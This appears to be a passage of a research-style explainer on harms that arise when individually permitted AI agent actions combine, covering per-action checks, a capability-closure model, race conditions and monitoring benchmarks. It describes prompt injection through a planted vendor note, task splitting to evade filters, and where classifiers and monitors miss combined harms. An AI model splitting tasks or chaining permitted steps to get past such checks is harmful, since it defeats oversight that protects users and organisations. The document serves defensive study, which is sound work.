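# Harms that arise only when individually permitted AI agent actions are combined

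## What it means for permitted actions to be harmful only together

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before the next step. A tool call is a request to run a function, such as reading a file, sending an email or changing a record. Because these calls have effects outside the conversation, developers usually add a safeguard before the function runs, typically one that checks each call separately. Such a safeguard can miss combined harm, which occurs when several actions that each passed their own check together overspend a budget, expose somebody's data or destroy a file.

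### How an agent acts

The model requests actions, and other software runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this cycle for the company's Claude models. A developer supplies a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The developer's program runs the operation and appends the result to the conversation, and the model then makes another request or gives a final answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation instead. The ordered record of all actions and results in a run is its trace.

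Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that once an agent reads a value, it stays in the agent's context as a fixed premise. If somebody changes the original a minute later, the agent keeps reasoning from the old value until it reads the original again or receives a message about the change.

This matters mainly because few deployments have one agent making one call at a time on a system nobody else touches. By default, Claude may request several calls in a single response. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the interface prescribes no order for them, so the developer's program can run them all at once or one after another. Anthropic suggests that running them in sequence may be better for tools with side effects or shared state, but the developer decides. People also run several agents side by side on the same files, documents or cloud systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's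 coding agent, has an experimental mode in which a lead session divides work among teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a file lock that keeps two teammates from claiming the same task. For the project's own files, the guide only advises giving each teammate a different set, since two teammates editing one file overwrite each other's work.

The common way to attach tools to an agent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a server publishes named tools with descriptions of their inputs, and the agent's software lists and calls them. In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The version they released that month removed sessions, so each request is now independent and any copy of a server can answer it, which makes servers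 much easier to scale. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, has to issue an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument, according to the tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification. The protocol itself therefore does not link one call to the one before it, and anyone who wants a history of calls has to build and keep one.

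### What a check has to go on

A per-action check is a rule or classifier that allows or blocks one action without regard to the others. The simplest kind uses only the tool's name. The July version of MCP puts that name in a header, a label outside the message body, so that a gateway between agent and server can authorize a call without reading the body. Argument values appear in headers only if the server's developer chooses to copy them there, and the specification warns against copying sensitive ones. A gateway that reads only headers can identify a call as an attempt to send an email but can determine little else about the email.

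Many checks also receive an action's arguments, such as the recipient, the file path or the amount of a refund. A person who approves actions by hand gets them too, if the prompt displays them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little this can help. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report file. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is forbidden because the report contains raw rows and the user said at the start to send only totals, but a prompt that describes only the next step shows neither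 the rows nor the restriction.

People also approve prompts out of habit. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and in a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% stopped a visibly dangerous command. The auditor's prompt would show even fewer signs of danger.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have run by default in auto mode, where a classifier does most of this reviewing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's current and earlier tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier, and removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Since the classifier sees earlier calls, it does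 not judge each action entirely in isolation. When an agent runs a script it wrote earlier, for example, the classifier can take the script into account. But without tool results, it often cannot tell where information came from. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the job number from a query or made it up, a limitation Anthropic accepts. Whether such a classifier would catch the invoice case probably depends on whether the earlier call contains the raw rows or only a command that fetched them.

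### The definition

Combined harm occurs when the per-action check allows every action in a trace a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, but the trace violates a policy Φ. The policy is a condition on the whole trace, such as "refunds in this run never exceed the budget" or "nothing built from raw invoice rows leaves the company".

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines the closest formal counterpart, "compositional authorization failure". The local check in this definition uses both the action and the current state of the system, so it has more information than a check that uses only the action's arguments. The policy can also be a condition on several runs together, so a set of traces can violate it even if each trace is acceptable by itself.

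For the definition to be useful, the check must block every action that would break the policy alone. If it allowed everything, any misdeed would count as combined harm. Combined harm also differs from violations that occur because the agent lacks an existing fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) concerns agents that break an organisation's rules because the deciding fact is missing from the model's context. One action is enough for that, whereas combined harm takes at least two, though the two problems overlap when an earlier action created the missing fact.

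### Four forms

A race condition is a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which concurrent actors' steps happen, called their interleaving. In a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, an agent checks a condition, something changes it, and the agent then acts as if it still held. The change can come from another agent, but *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) also lists lagging copies of a database and replies that time out after a write has succeeded, so that even a lone agent that retries performs the same action twice.

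Agents can reveal forbidden information through disclosures that are each permitted. In an example from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), one agent links customer numbers to names, another holds purchase records and a third holds insurance claims. Each agent's answer is harmless alone, but together the answers reveal that a named man with no diagnosis is monitoring himself for heart trouble. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) ranks such leaks as the privacy outcome that per-step controls address least.

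In a chain of tool calls, each permitted step sets up the next. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that compresses a document, deletes the original as a duplicate, and then clears out old archives, deleting the only remaining copy.

Task splitting divides a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. The requester can spread them over separate conversations, accounts or models, so that no single trace contains the whole task. Li and colleagues cite an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the perpetrators broke their objectives into small, innocent-looking pieces.

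Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately and under different names. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) found that even within work on coding agents, check-to-use races and threats to MCP have separate literatures, although both problems depend on whether a validated state still holds when the agent acts.

### Permitted, given what the check knows

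Whether an action counts as permitted depends on the information used to judge it. The same code upload can be routine or a leak, depending on its destination. During 2026, Anthropic began giving its classifier the destination of a code upload (public, private or trusted) and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the current status of the repository. With this information, the classifier can block commands that it previously would have had little basis for blocking.

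A check with enough memory and access can prevent some combined harms. In the archive example, a check that can look up whether another copy of the document exists would stop the last deletion. Similarly, a check that keeps a running total would stop an action that exceeds a budget. More generally, if a policy concerns a single run and any violation is evident at a definite point, then some last action completes the violation, and such a check could refuse that action.

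Refusing the action that completes the harm may be the wrong remedy. Lyu and colleagues recorded a run on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs services across many machines. One agent had to find and repair every service on a faulty version, while another prepared a "canary", a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of live traffic. The repairing agent listed the services before the canary existed, and the other agent copied the faulty version before the repair. Both reported success, but the canary was left on the faulty version. This would not have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. If the system had enforced the invariant (a condition that must always hold) that the canary runs the same version as the live service, it would have blocked the repair everyone wanted, because repairing the live service is what made the versions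 differ.

Elsewhere there is no action to blame at all. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may disclose when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy times influence what it discloses. Suppose it offers one free slot when a busy block is an ordinary meeting and a different free slot when the block is a confidential interview. Either offer is unobjectionable. The fault is that the offer depends on the secret, and that appears only when someone compares the two runs. (They prove that a monitor confined to single runs cannot detect this without false alarms, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) has a related theorem about combining safe sets of capabilities.)

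The last step of some harms happens outside the system. The person who questions the three agents about customers combines their answers in private. None of the agents holds the others' tables, and the questioner may have background knowledge that no log inside the system contains. A check with a full record of earlier answers could perhaps refuse the last one, but it would have to rely on a guess about what the questioner already knew.

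### Accident and attack

Nobody attacked the cluster, and races often arise this way, from agents doing ordinary work at the wrong moment. Leaks can also happen without an attacker, when an assistant answers several honest colleagues who later share what it told them. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) documents harm caused through an authorized action in a setting where agents competed but there was no adversary. Research on chains and split tasks focuses mostly on attacks, in which a person picks steps that each look innocent. But a user who had forgotten what the archive held could lose the document in the same way.

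The difference between an accident and an attack matters most for safeguards that judge intent. A filter for malicious requests cannot catch an accident, because an accident involves no malicious request. A low accident rate is also weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker can adapt to refusals and try again. The actions alone often do not show whether the harm was an accident or an attack. In the scheduling case, as Pandey and colleagues note, the telltale difference between the offers could come from an innocent tie-break, a deliberate choice or a planted instruction, and no per-action guard can distinguish these causes.

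### Where the pieces come together

The place where the actions combine is a better guide to choosing a defence than the motive behind them, because a check can stop a harmful combination only if it has access to that place before the damage occurs.

The pieces often meet in shared state, such as a file, an account balance or a cluster, no matter which agent supplied them. The system that holds this state can run a commit guard, which checks an action at the moment it takes effect, when the agent's own information may be out of date. The invoice rows, however, moved from a table into a report and from the report towards an email, and no stored record ever held an improper value. Catching this kind of harm depends on knowing where the data came from, so the matching tool is a taint label, a mark that travels with data and records its origin or who may see it. Neither tool works once the pieces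 have left the system and are in a questioner's notes or spread across accounts at unrelated companies. For these cases, an operator has to act earlier, at the point of release, using whatever record it has kept of past requests and answers.

The four forms do not correspond exactly to these places. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) describes two agents that each contribute a harmless fragment and a third component that joins the fragments into an access code for the person who asked. This is aggregation, as with the customer data, but the complete code exists inside the system just before it is sent, so a check at that point can test whether the requester may have it. If the requester had collected the two fragments directly, no component would have held the whole code.

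## Why approving each part does not make the whole safe

Joining two harmless fragments into an access code is close to the simplest combined harm possible. In *Safety is Non-Compositional* (March 2026), Cosimo Spera used a small mathematical model of such cases to prove that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. The proof takes only a few lines, and the model also shows when separate approval is enough and what someone would need to know to approve the whole.

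### Rules that need all their inputs

A capability, in this model, is anything an agent can do or get hold of: reading a customer table, say, or emailing people outside the company. A rule states what becomes possible when certain capabilities are present together. It has a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and it fires only if every input is there. The mathematical name for such a rule is a hyperedge. (An edge in an ordinary graph runs from one point to another, while a hyperedge can start from several points at once.)

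The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that can be reached from A. One computes it by starting with A, applying every rule whose inputs are all present, adding the outputs, and repeating until nothing new appears. The result is the smallest set that contains A and that no rule can enlarge. Whoever sets the policy also names a forbidden set F. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing from F, and the safe region is the collection of all safe sets.

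Spera's example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and a single rule that produces f from u₁ and u₂ together. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure, meaning the set plus everything the rule can add, does not contain f. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because the rule needs both inputs and so adds nothing to either set. Their union, {u₁, u₂}, is unsafe because the rule adds f, making the closure {u₁, u₂, f}. This proves the theorem that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

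Inspecting u₁ more carefully would not help, since the verdict on u₁ was correct. The theorem rules out relying only on a "safe" verdict for each part, but it still allows methods that also specify what each part needs from the others, as proof rules for concurrent programs do.

### When separate approval is enough

Suppose every rule has just one input. Then cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and safe sets stay safe together.

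To see why, note first that adding capabilities never shrinks a closure, because any rule that fires from a smaller set also fires from a larger one. So cl(A ∪ B) contains both cl(A) and cl(B). For the other direction, put the two closures together and call the result D. Any rule that fires from D has its one input in cl(A) or in cl(B), and that closure already contains the rule's outputs. No rule can enlarge D, then. Since D contains A ∪ B, and cl(A ∪ B) is the smallest such set that no rule can enlarge, D contains cl(A ∪ B) too. If neither closure has a forbidden item in it, neither does their union. (Spera states this only for closures that do not overlap, but the proof does not need the restriction.)

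So this kind of harm requires a joint rule, meaning one with several inputs, but not every joint rule causes harm. In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera asserts that safety fails to compose in any system with joint rules. That claim is too broad, because a rule that turns a price list and a template into an ordinary invoice is harmless.

An unsafe set is minimal if removing any one member makes it safe. Separate approval works if and only if every minimal unsafe set has a single member. If a minimal unsafe set has two or more members, splitting it in two gives two safe parts that are unsafe together. If every minimal unsafe set has a single member, then any unsafe union contains one of those members, and the part it came from was already unsafe.

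The larger a minimal unsafe set is, the more ways it can be split into two safe parts. One with k members can be split in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, which is 1 way for a pair, 7 for a set of four and 511 for a set of ten. *Safety as Computation* (2026) gives this count as a minimum for any rule with k inputs and a forbidden output, but the count is right only if no smaller group of those inputs is already unsafe.

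### Checking a whole group

A closure is quick to compute. Suppose an office assistant can read a customer table, read insurance claims and email outsiders. Combining the table with the claims gives a profile that links names to illnesses, and combining the profile with outside email gives a leak, which is forbidden. The standard algorithm gives each rule a counter of missing inputs and works through the available capabilities one by one. Both counters start at two. The customer table lowers the profile rule's counter to one and the claims lower it to zero, so the rule fires and the algorithm adds the profile to the queue. Email then lowers the leak rule's counter to one and the profile lowers it to zero, so the algorithm adds the leak to the closure.

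The algorithm processes each capability at most once and lowers each counter at most once per input. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k inputs to a rule, the number of elementary steps grows in proportion to n + mk. For 30 capabilities and 300 rules of up to four inputs, that is around 1,200 steps.

In this example, any two of the three starting capabilities are safe together, but all three together allow the leak. A reviewer who approved every pair would still miss it. *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes the best-known real case, in which an untrusted message, a private database and an outbound tool, each useful alone, together let an attacker's planted instruction send data out.

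Spera extends the model to groups of agents by pooling their capabilities. If each agent is safe alone, the group is unsafe exactly when the pool contains a minimal unsafe set. A pool that contains such a set is unsafe because adding capabilities never shrinks a closure. Conversely, any unsafe pool can be reduced to a minimal unsafe set by removing capabilities one at a time for as long as the remainder stays unsafe.

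Spera suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets in advance and checking the list whenever a new group forms. This seems roundabout if the goal is a yes or no, since computing the closure of the pool once gives the same answer in linear time, and the list can be enormous. The minimal unsafe sets are more useful for deciding what to do next, because each one identifies the capabilities involved, and withdrawing any one of them from the whole group breaks that combination. Both methods require someone to know the whole pool. A platform that runs all the agents can know it, but nobody does when part of it is in a questioner's private notes.

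### Three results that fail

*Safety is Non-Compositional* builds much more on the theorem, but three of the further results are wrong under the paper's own definitions. Two of them fail even on the three-capability example.

Spera claims that capabilities have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that adding a capability to a larger set never enlarges the closure more than adding it to a smaller one. But u₂ adds only itself when added alone, and adds both itself and f when added after u₁. The proof appears to treat the size of a closure as if it were rank, a different measure that does have diminishing returns in some structures.

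Because the claim is false, Spera's guarantee about choosing capabilities greedily also fails. Spera infers that picking whichever capability adds most at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. In a counterexample, two capabilities unlock 100 further items together but nothing separately, while two decoys each unlock one item alone. Allowed two picks, the greedy method takes the decoys and gains 4 items, including the decoys themselves, instead of 102. A reviewer who ranks new tools by what each would add by itself makes the same mistake, because each half of a dangerous pair seems minor until the other is installed.

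The definition of a minimal unsafe set gives a fast way to check whether a given set B is one. The check computes the closure of B to confirm that it contains something forbidden, then confirms that removing any one member leaves a safe set. This takes |B| + 1 closures, or four for the office example. Spera, however, says that the problem is coNP-complete, which would place it among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs, and repeats the claim in the Datalog paper. The claim could be true only if P = coNP, that is, if every problem in that class had a fast solution, which few specialists believe.

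*Unique key Horn functions* (Bérczi, Boros and colleagues, 2020) studies minimal keys, the smallest groups of database columns whose values fix all the others. If we add a rule that any forbidden item yields everything, minimal unsafe sets become minimal keys, so the paper's results apply to them too. Its method finds each further set quickly, but there can be exponentially many. For example, if a harm needs ten ingredients and two interchangeable tools can supply each one, those 20 tools alone form 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. Finding the smallest minimal unsafe set, leaving aside the forbidden items themselves, is hard even approximately. Under a standard conjecture, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of capabilities.

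The last error is in the "first-step lemma". Spera defines the near-miss frontier as the capabilities that can be added safely and are the single missing input of some rule, and claims in the lemma that every new capability an agent can safely add is on this frontier. An agent with no capabilities in the three-capability example is a counterexample. It can safely add u₁, but the only rule lacks two inputs, so the frontier is empty. In the proof, Spera infers that a rule must have been one input short because the closure grew, but here the closure grows only because u₁ itself joins it.

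This matters because Spera uses the lemma to show that a summary called the safe audit surface accounts for everything an agent could safely acquire. If f is harmless, the agent can acquire it in two safe steps, yet a short summary can omit it. The summary also lists the capabilities with the largest individual gains, so a long enough list would cover the omission, but it would have to name nearly every capability.

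The theorem on unions survives all of this, since its proof uses nothing beyond the definition of closure.

### How often the parts depend on each other

Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tool-using tasks, ToolBench and TaskBench. At least one appeared in 42.6% of all runs, with 47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench. An automatic rule inferred the dependencies for ToolBench, and two people checked it by labelling a tenth of the sample. TaskBench supplies its own graph of which steps depend on which others.

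The figure counts runs of ordinary tasks in which one step needs the results of two others, as when a booking needs both a date and a customer number. It suggests that models built only from one-input rules would misdescribe a lot of agent work, but it doesn't estimate how often permitted actions add up to a violation.

The Datalog paper makes these measurements harder to interpret. In it, Spera attributes the 42.6% to a telecom deployment with 12 capabilities, and presents a related figure of 38.2% as cases in which two safe sets jointly reach something forbidden. In the original paper, the 38.2% counts cases in which a planner started a step before all its inputs had arrived. Spera also has a commercial interest in the framework through a provisional patent. None of this affects the proof, which anyone can check by hand, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the measurements.

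Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on harm in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They downloaded 1,520 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend a coding assistant, from the public registry ClawHub. A pattern-matching program checked each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and the team forbade ten combinations of these capabilities. No forbidden combination appeared in 651 of the skills individually, but one appeared in 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills.

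Most of those alarms were false. A human reviewer, assisted by two language models, judged 200 flagged cases and found real risk in an estimated 18.2% (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%). This implies that perhaps 4% of all pairs, or about 8,600 pairs in one registry, carry real risk that a scan of one skill at a time cannot find.

Closure shows what such a pair of skills makes possible, but not whether an agent would do it. When Wang and colleagues directly asked models to download and run a program, some complied and some refused. In a control that kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. In this test, the outcome depended on what the model was willing to do, and the particular pair of skills made little difference.

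In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing combinations that change behaviour. They study agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools as they work. For example, one update might add Bob to an authorised group, and another might add a bank account that the group may use. Bob can reach the account only if both updates are in place.

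The team ran each task with neither update, with each alone, and with both. They kept only cases in which the first three runs were safe and both updates left the agent able to do its job. With both updates, they found 43 failures: 22 of 157 eligible cases on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another, and 19 of 1,243 on a third. The rates are weak evidence about deployed agents because the 157 cases are variants of a single refund calculation, and the team did not set out to estimate prevalence.

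They also tested updates three at a time, counting an unsafe triple as a failure only if all seven smaller configurations, including the one with no updates, were safe. Of 716 eligible triples, 18 failed. In these cases, as in the office example, every pair was approved but the triple was unsafe.

### Counting combinations and finding the rules

If approving the parts is not enough, the obvious remedy is to approve the combinations. The numbers grow quickly.

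| Tools | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 27,405 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |

Reviewing every combination of two, three or four tools from a set of 30, at one minute each, would take about 13 forty-hour weeks. A thirty-first tool would add 4,525 combinations of those sizes. For agents that update themselves, the count starts over with every change. Zhang and colleagues calculate that three kinds of component with n versions each give 3n² + n³ combinations, which is 9,200 for 20 versions. In their tests, running a safety check on every candidate action, which doesn't require listing the combinations in advance, still added 80 to 140 seconds per task.

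When the rules are known, nobody has to go through the table, because one closure covers every combination within the installed set. Wang and colleagues' install-time checker, which looks for their ten forbidden combinations, takes less than a millisecond. Written rules can also help during a run. A safeguard in *Unsafe Only in Combination* models dangerous combinations as weighted hyperedges and alters tool calls that would complete one. Across tasks from three test suites, it cut the attacker's success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%.

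It is hard to know what rules are needed for combinations of tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to add tools that then interact in ways people struggle to anticipate. A tool's description seldom mentions what the tool makes possible alongside another company's tool.

One could try to find dangerous combinations by testing sets of tools and noting which sets lead to harm. Finding m unknown combinations of at most d members this way can take on the order of (2m/d)^(d/2) tests. Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang (2022) cite this lower bound in *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs*, and *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) credits it to Dana Angluin and Jiang Chen. For 60 combinations, ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 60 tests if they are pairs,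 900 if they have up to four members and 8,000 if they have up to six.

The bound also assumes that each test gives a reliable yes or no. An agent that behaves well in one trial may not in the next, so real agents would need more tests. Balkanski and colleagues need far fewer tests if no item belongs to more than one dangerous combination. Tools probably don't meet that condition, since an email tool can be the last step in many different leaks.

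Rules can also be extracted from logs of past runs. *Safety as Computation* gives a method for doing this, with an upper bound on the chance of keeping a false rule. The bound shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. But missing a rule is worse for safety than keeping a false one, and the method can't extract a rule against a dangerous combination that nobody has used yet, because the logs contain no record of it.

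The model cannot represent some harms, even well-understood ones. Spera proves that the model has the same expressive power as the simplest fragment of Datalog, a rule language from database research. In that fragment, adding facts can never cancel a conclusion, so an unsafe set stays unsafe whatever one adds to it. But emptying an archive is harmful only if no other copy of the document exists, so adding a backup tool ought to make that set safe again.

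The model also does not represent repetition or order. Two $60 refunds exceed a $100 budget, but they use one capability twice, and a set contains it only once. One can treat every possible refund as a separate capability, but then every combination that exceeds the budget needs its own rule. Timing is harder to add. The two agents on the Kubernetes cluster, with the same capabilities, would have left the canary on the right version if they had worked one after the other.

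## Race conditions between concurrent agent actions

Two permitted actions can be harmful or harmless depending only on their timing, which Spera's model leaves out. Suppose a company has $400 left in its refund budget and uses two agents to answer complaints. Each agent reads the remaining budget and approves a $300 refund if the budget covers it. If both read $400 before either records its refund, each correctly approves $300 based on the balance it read, and the company pays out $600.

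### One budget, six orders

Each agent reads the balance (R), then decides on the refund and records the decision (W). Because each agent reads before deciding, the four steps of agents A and B can occur in six orders.

| Order of steps | A reads | B reads | Total refunded | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(A), W(A), R(B), W(B) | $400 | $100 | $300 | Yes |
| R(A), R(B), W(A), W(B) | $400 | $400 | $600 | No |
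| R(A), R(B), W(B), W(A) | $400 | $400 | $600 | No |
| R(B), R(A), W(A), W(B) | $400 | $400 | $600 | No |
| R(B), R(A), W(B), W(A) | $400 | $400 | $600 | No |
| R(B), W(B), R(A), W(A) | $100 | $400 | $300 | Yes |

Four of the six orders break the invariant that refunds never exceed the budget. In the other two, one agent finishes before the other begins, so the second agent reads $100 and refuses. A concurrent execution is serializable if it gives the same result as running the agents one after another in some order. The company never pays out $600 when the agents run one after another, so the four executions that overspend are not serializable. Overlap doesn't always lead to overspending. If each refund were $150, the company would stay within budget in all six orders.

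The share of safe orders shrinks as the number of agents grows. If n agents each want to refund $300, an order is safe only if the first agent to read also decides before any other agent reads. After that first read, 2n − 1 steps remain. Across all possible orders, the first reader's decision falls equally often in each of those positions, so it comes next in 1/(2n − 1) of the orders, which is a third for two agents and one in 19 for ten.

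These figures are shares of the possible orders, which are not equally likely in practice. Whether two agents overlap depends on when they start and how long each takes between reading and recording. If two complaints arrive at random moments in an eight-hour day and each agent takes 10 seconds, the chance of an overlap is about 0.07%. For two programs that each take 10 milliseconds, the chance is about one in 1.4 million. But if a dispatcher starts both agents at once, they will almost certainly overlap.

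A guard that checks the balance before allowing each refund may not prevent the overspend, because if it handles two requests at once, it can read $400 for both before either refund is deducted. A running total prevents the overspend only if the system that holds the balance checks it and deducts the refund in one indivisible step.

### Stale reads, lost updates and write skew

The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a condition and acting on it. If another agent writes during this gap, three kinds of fault can result.

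| Fault | Schedule |
|---|---|
| Stale read | A reads x, B writes x, A writes y on the basis of the old x |
| Lost update | A reads x, B reads x, A writes x, B writes x over A's version |
| Write skew | A reads x, B reads y, A writes y, B writes x |

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stale read between two coding agents. Agent A reads a file of helper functions and starts writing a program that calls one of them. Meanwhile, agent B renames that function. Both complete their tasks correctly as they understood them, but A's program now calls a function that does not exist.

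*S-Bus* (2026) defines a lost update as a history in which two agents read the same version of an item, both prepare a change, and both commit on the assumption that the version is still current. In the refund example, the company overspends by $200 however the agents record the payments, but the recording method determines whether an update is lost. If each agent writes "$100 left", the second entry replaces the first, and the ledger shows $100 even though $600 has been paid out. If each agent subtracts $300, the ledger shows −$200, which reveals the overspending.

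In write skew, the agents change different items, and each change invalidates what the other agent had read. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban et al., 2027) describes how this could break a code repository. One agent finds no references to an attribute and deletes its definition. Meanwhile, another agent sees the definition and adds a reference to the attribute. Because the agents edit different files, the version-control software merges their work without reporting a conflict, and the code now refers to an attribute that no longer exists.

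That case is an illustration, but a race with the same structure occurred in an actual run and left the canary in the Kubernetes cluster on the faulty version. The harmful sequence took about eight seconds. The repairing agent saw the new canary in its closing check but judged it to be outside the incident it had to fix.

Giving each agent its own files, as Anthropic's guide for teams of agents advises, prevents lost updates but not the other two faults. Lyu and colleagues point out that the agents on the cluster already followed this rule, since one repaired existing services and the other only created new objects. The fault still occurred because it arose from what the agents had read, and the rule restricts only what they write.

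### Why agents make the gap longer

Programmers dealt with race conditions long before language models existed, usually in software that reads a value and acts on it within milliseconds. Agents' tools still run that quickly, but the model's reasoning between calls takes seconds to minutes, according to Yang and colleagues. Other agents can change the same file several times in that period.

The gap between reading a value and acting on it can also span many calls, since an agent may work for hours from values it read at the start. Agents read far more than they need, searching whole repositories or listing every service on a cluster, which makes it more likely that someone else's write will change something they have read. Much of this overlap is harmless, since a new line in a log file rarely affects anyone's plan, but it makes the harmful conflicts harder to identify.

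Plans and tool lists can become outdated, just as files and databases can. Yang et al. describe an agent that starts on a plan before a colleague's correction to it arrives. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) treats the list of available tools as shared state too, since it can change while an agent is planning.

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from each of two test suites and wrote a second task to conflict with each. When two agents worked on a pair without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a result that running the tasks one after the other, in either order, could have produced. The researchers designed the pairs to conflict, so this figure indicates how badly uncoordinated agents do when their tasks conflict, but not how often such conflicts occur.

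Mraz and colleagues ran four coding tasks with two Claude models in planning and working roles, averaging results over five runs. In one task, agents had to remove an outdated argument from Django, a web framework. Under the plan, three agents worked on separate parts of the code, but two of those parts shared a test file, and one relied on an attribute that an earlier step deleted. The agents finished without errors when they worked one at a time. When they ran in parallel in the planned order, they took about 40% less time but overwrote each other's work and relied on code that had since changed. The researchers then had the planner find the dependencies it had missed. With the corrected plan, both models succeeded and finished 1.23 times as fast as when the agents worked one at a time.

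(The deleted attribute is not strictly a race, since the agent that relied on it started after the deletion. The plan simply did not record the dependency.)

On the easiest task, later agents repaired earlier faults even without coordination, and working in parallel made the run up to 2.4 times as fast. On the other two tasks, every planner produced a defective plan however the agents ran, so those tasks provide little evidence about races.

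### Measuring the gap between tool calls

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for studying check-to-use gaps in tool-using agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. They removed tasks about planted instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then searched the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand for a call that reads something followed by a call that assumes it has not changed. They labelled 56 tasks as possibly vulnerable.

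The labels mark possible races, not demonstrated harm. In none of the reported measurements was a mailbox or balance changed between two calls to test how the agent would respond. The count therefore shows that agents' tasks very often contain a gap between calls, as expected when most tasks begin by looking something up, but it doesn't measure how often anything changes during that gap or how much those changes matter.

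Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures, using GPT-4o as the main model. The simplest rewrites the user's request before the agent plans, to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe task vulnerable. They suggest the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of plan. The more basic obstacle is probably that a refund agent has to know the balance before it can decide, no matter how the request is worded.

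The second countermeasure is a monitor that watches the sequence of calls. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and labels every ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check-then-use sequence. During a run, the monitor halts the agent before it completes such a pair and alerts the user. On AgentDojo's own solutions, the monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences, with an AUC of 0.62. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random vulnerable case above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On the plans the agent produced, it caught 14%, with an AUC of 0.57.

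If the AUC figures come from yes-or-no verdicts, they imply almost no false alarms, though only about ten safe tasks could have triggered one. The monitor's weakness is that it misses unsafe tasks. It has information about what each tool does in general, but not about what the user asked for or why the agent made the first call. The people who labelled the tasks considered both.

The third countermeasure, tool fusing, joins two risky calls into a single tool, so the model no longer has to think between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. How much protection that gives depends on how often others write. If conflicting writes arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance that at least one lands in the gap is

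1 − exp(−rate × gap).

At 0.1 conflicting writes per second, the chance that one lands in the gap is 1 − exp(−0.17), about 16%, before fusing and 1 − exp(−0.007), about 0.7%, afterwards. Fusing shortens the gap but doesn't remove it, so over 100 fused pairs at the same rate, the chance of at least one conflict is about 50%. Removing the gap entirely requires a lock or a transaction in the system that holds the data.

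Fusing the two calls also prevents the model from exercising judgment between them. This is harmless when the second call follows mechanically from the first, as when an agent looks up a channel and posts to it. Fusing is less suitable for a refund, where the agent may need to weigh the customer's history against the balance before paying.

With all three countermeasures in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labelling, which found 55 of 66 plans (83%) vulnerable. It probably counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, since the monitor catches 14% of vulnerable plans, or about eight of the 55, and eight is 12% of 66. If so, the improvement is about three fewer flagged runs, and both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

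### Races between an agent and a web page

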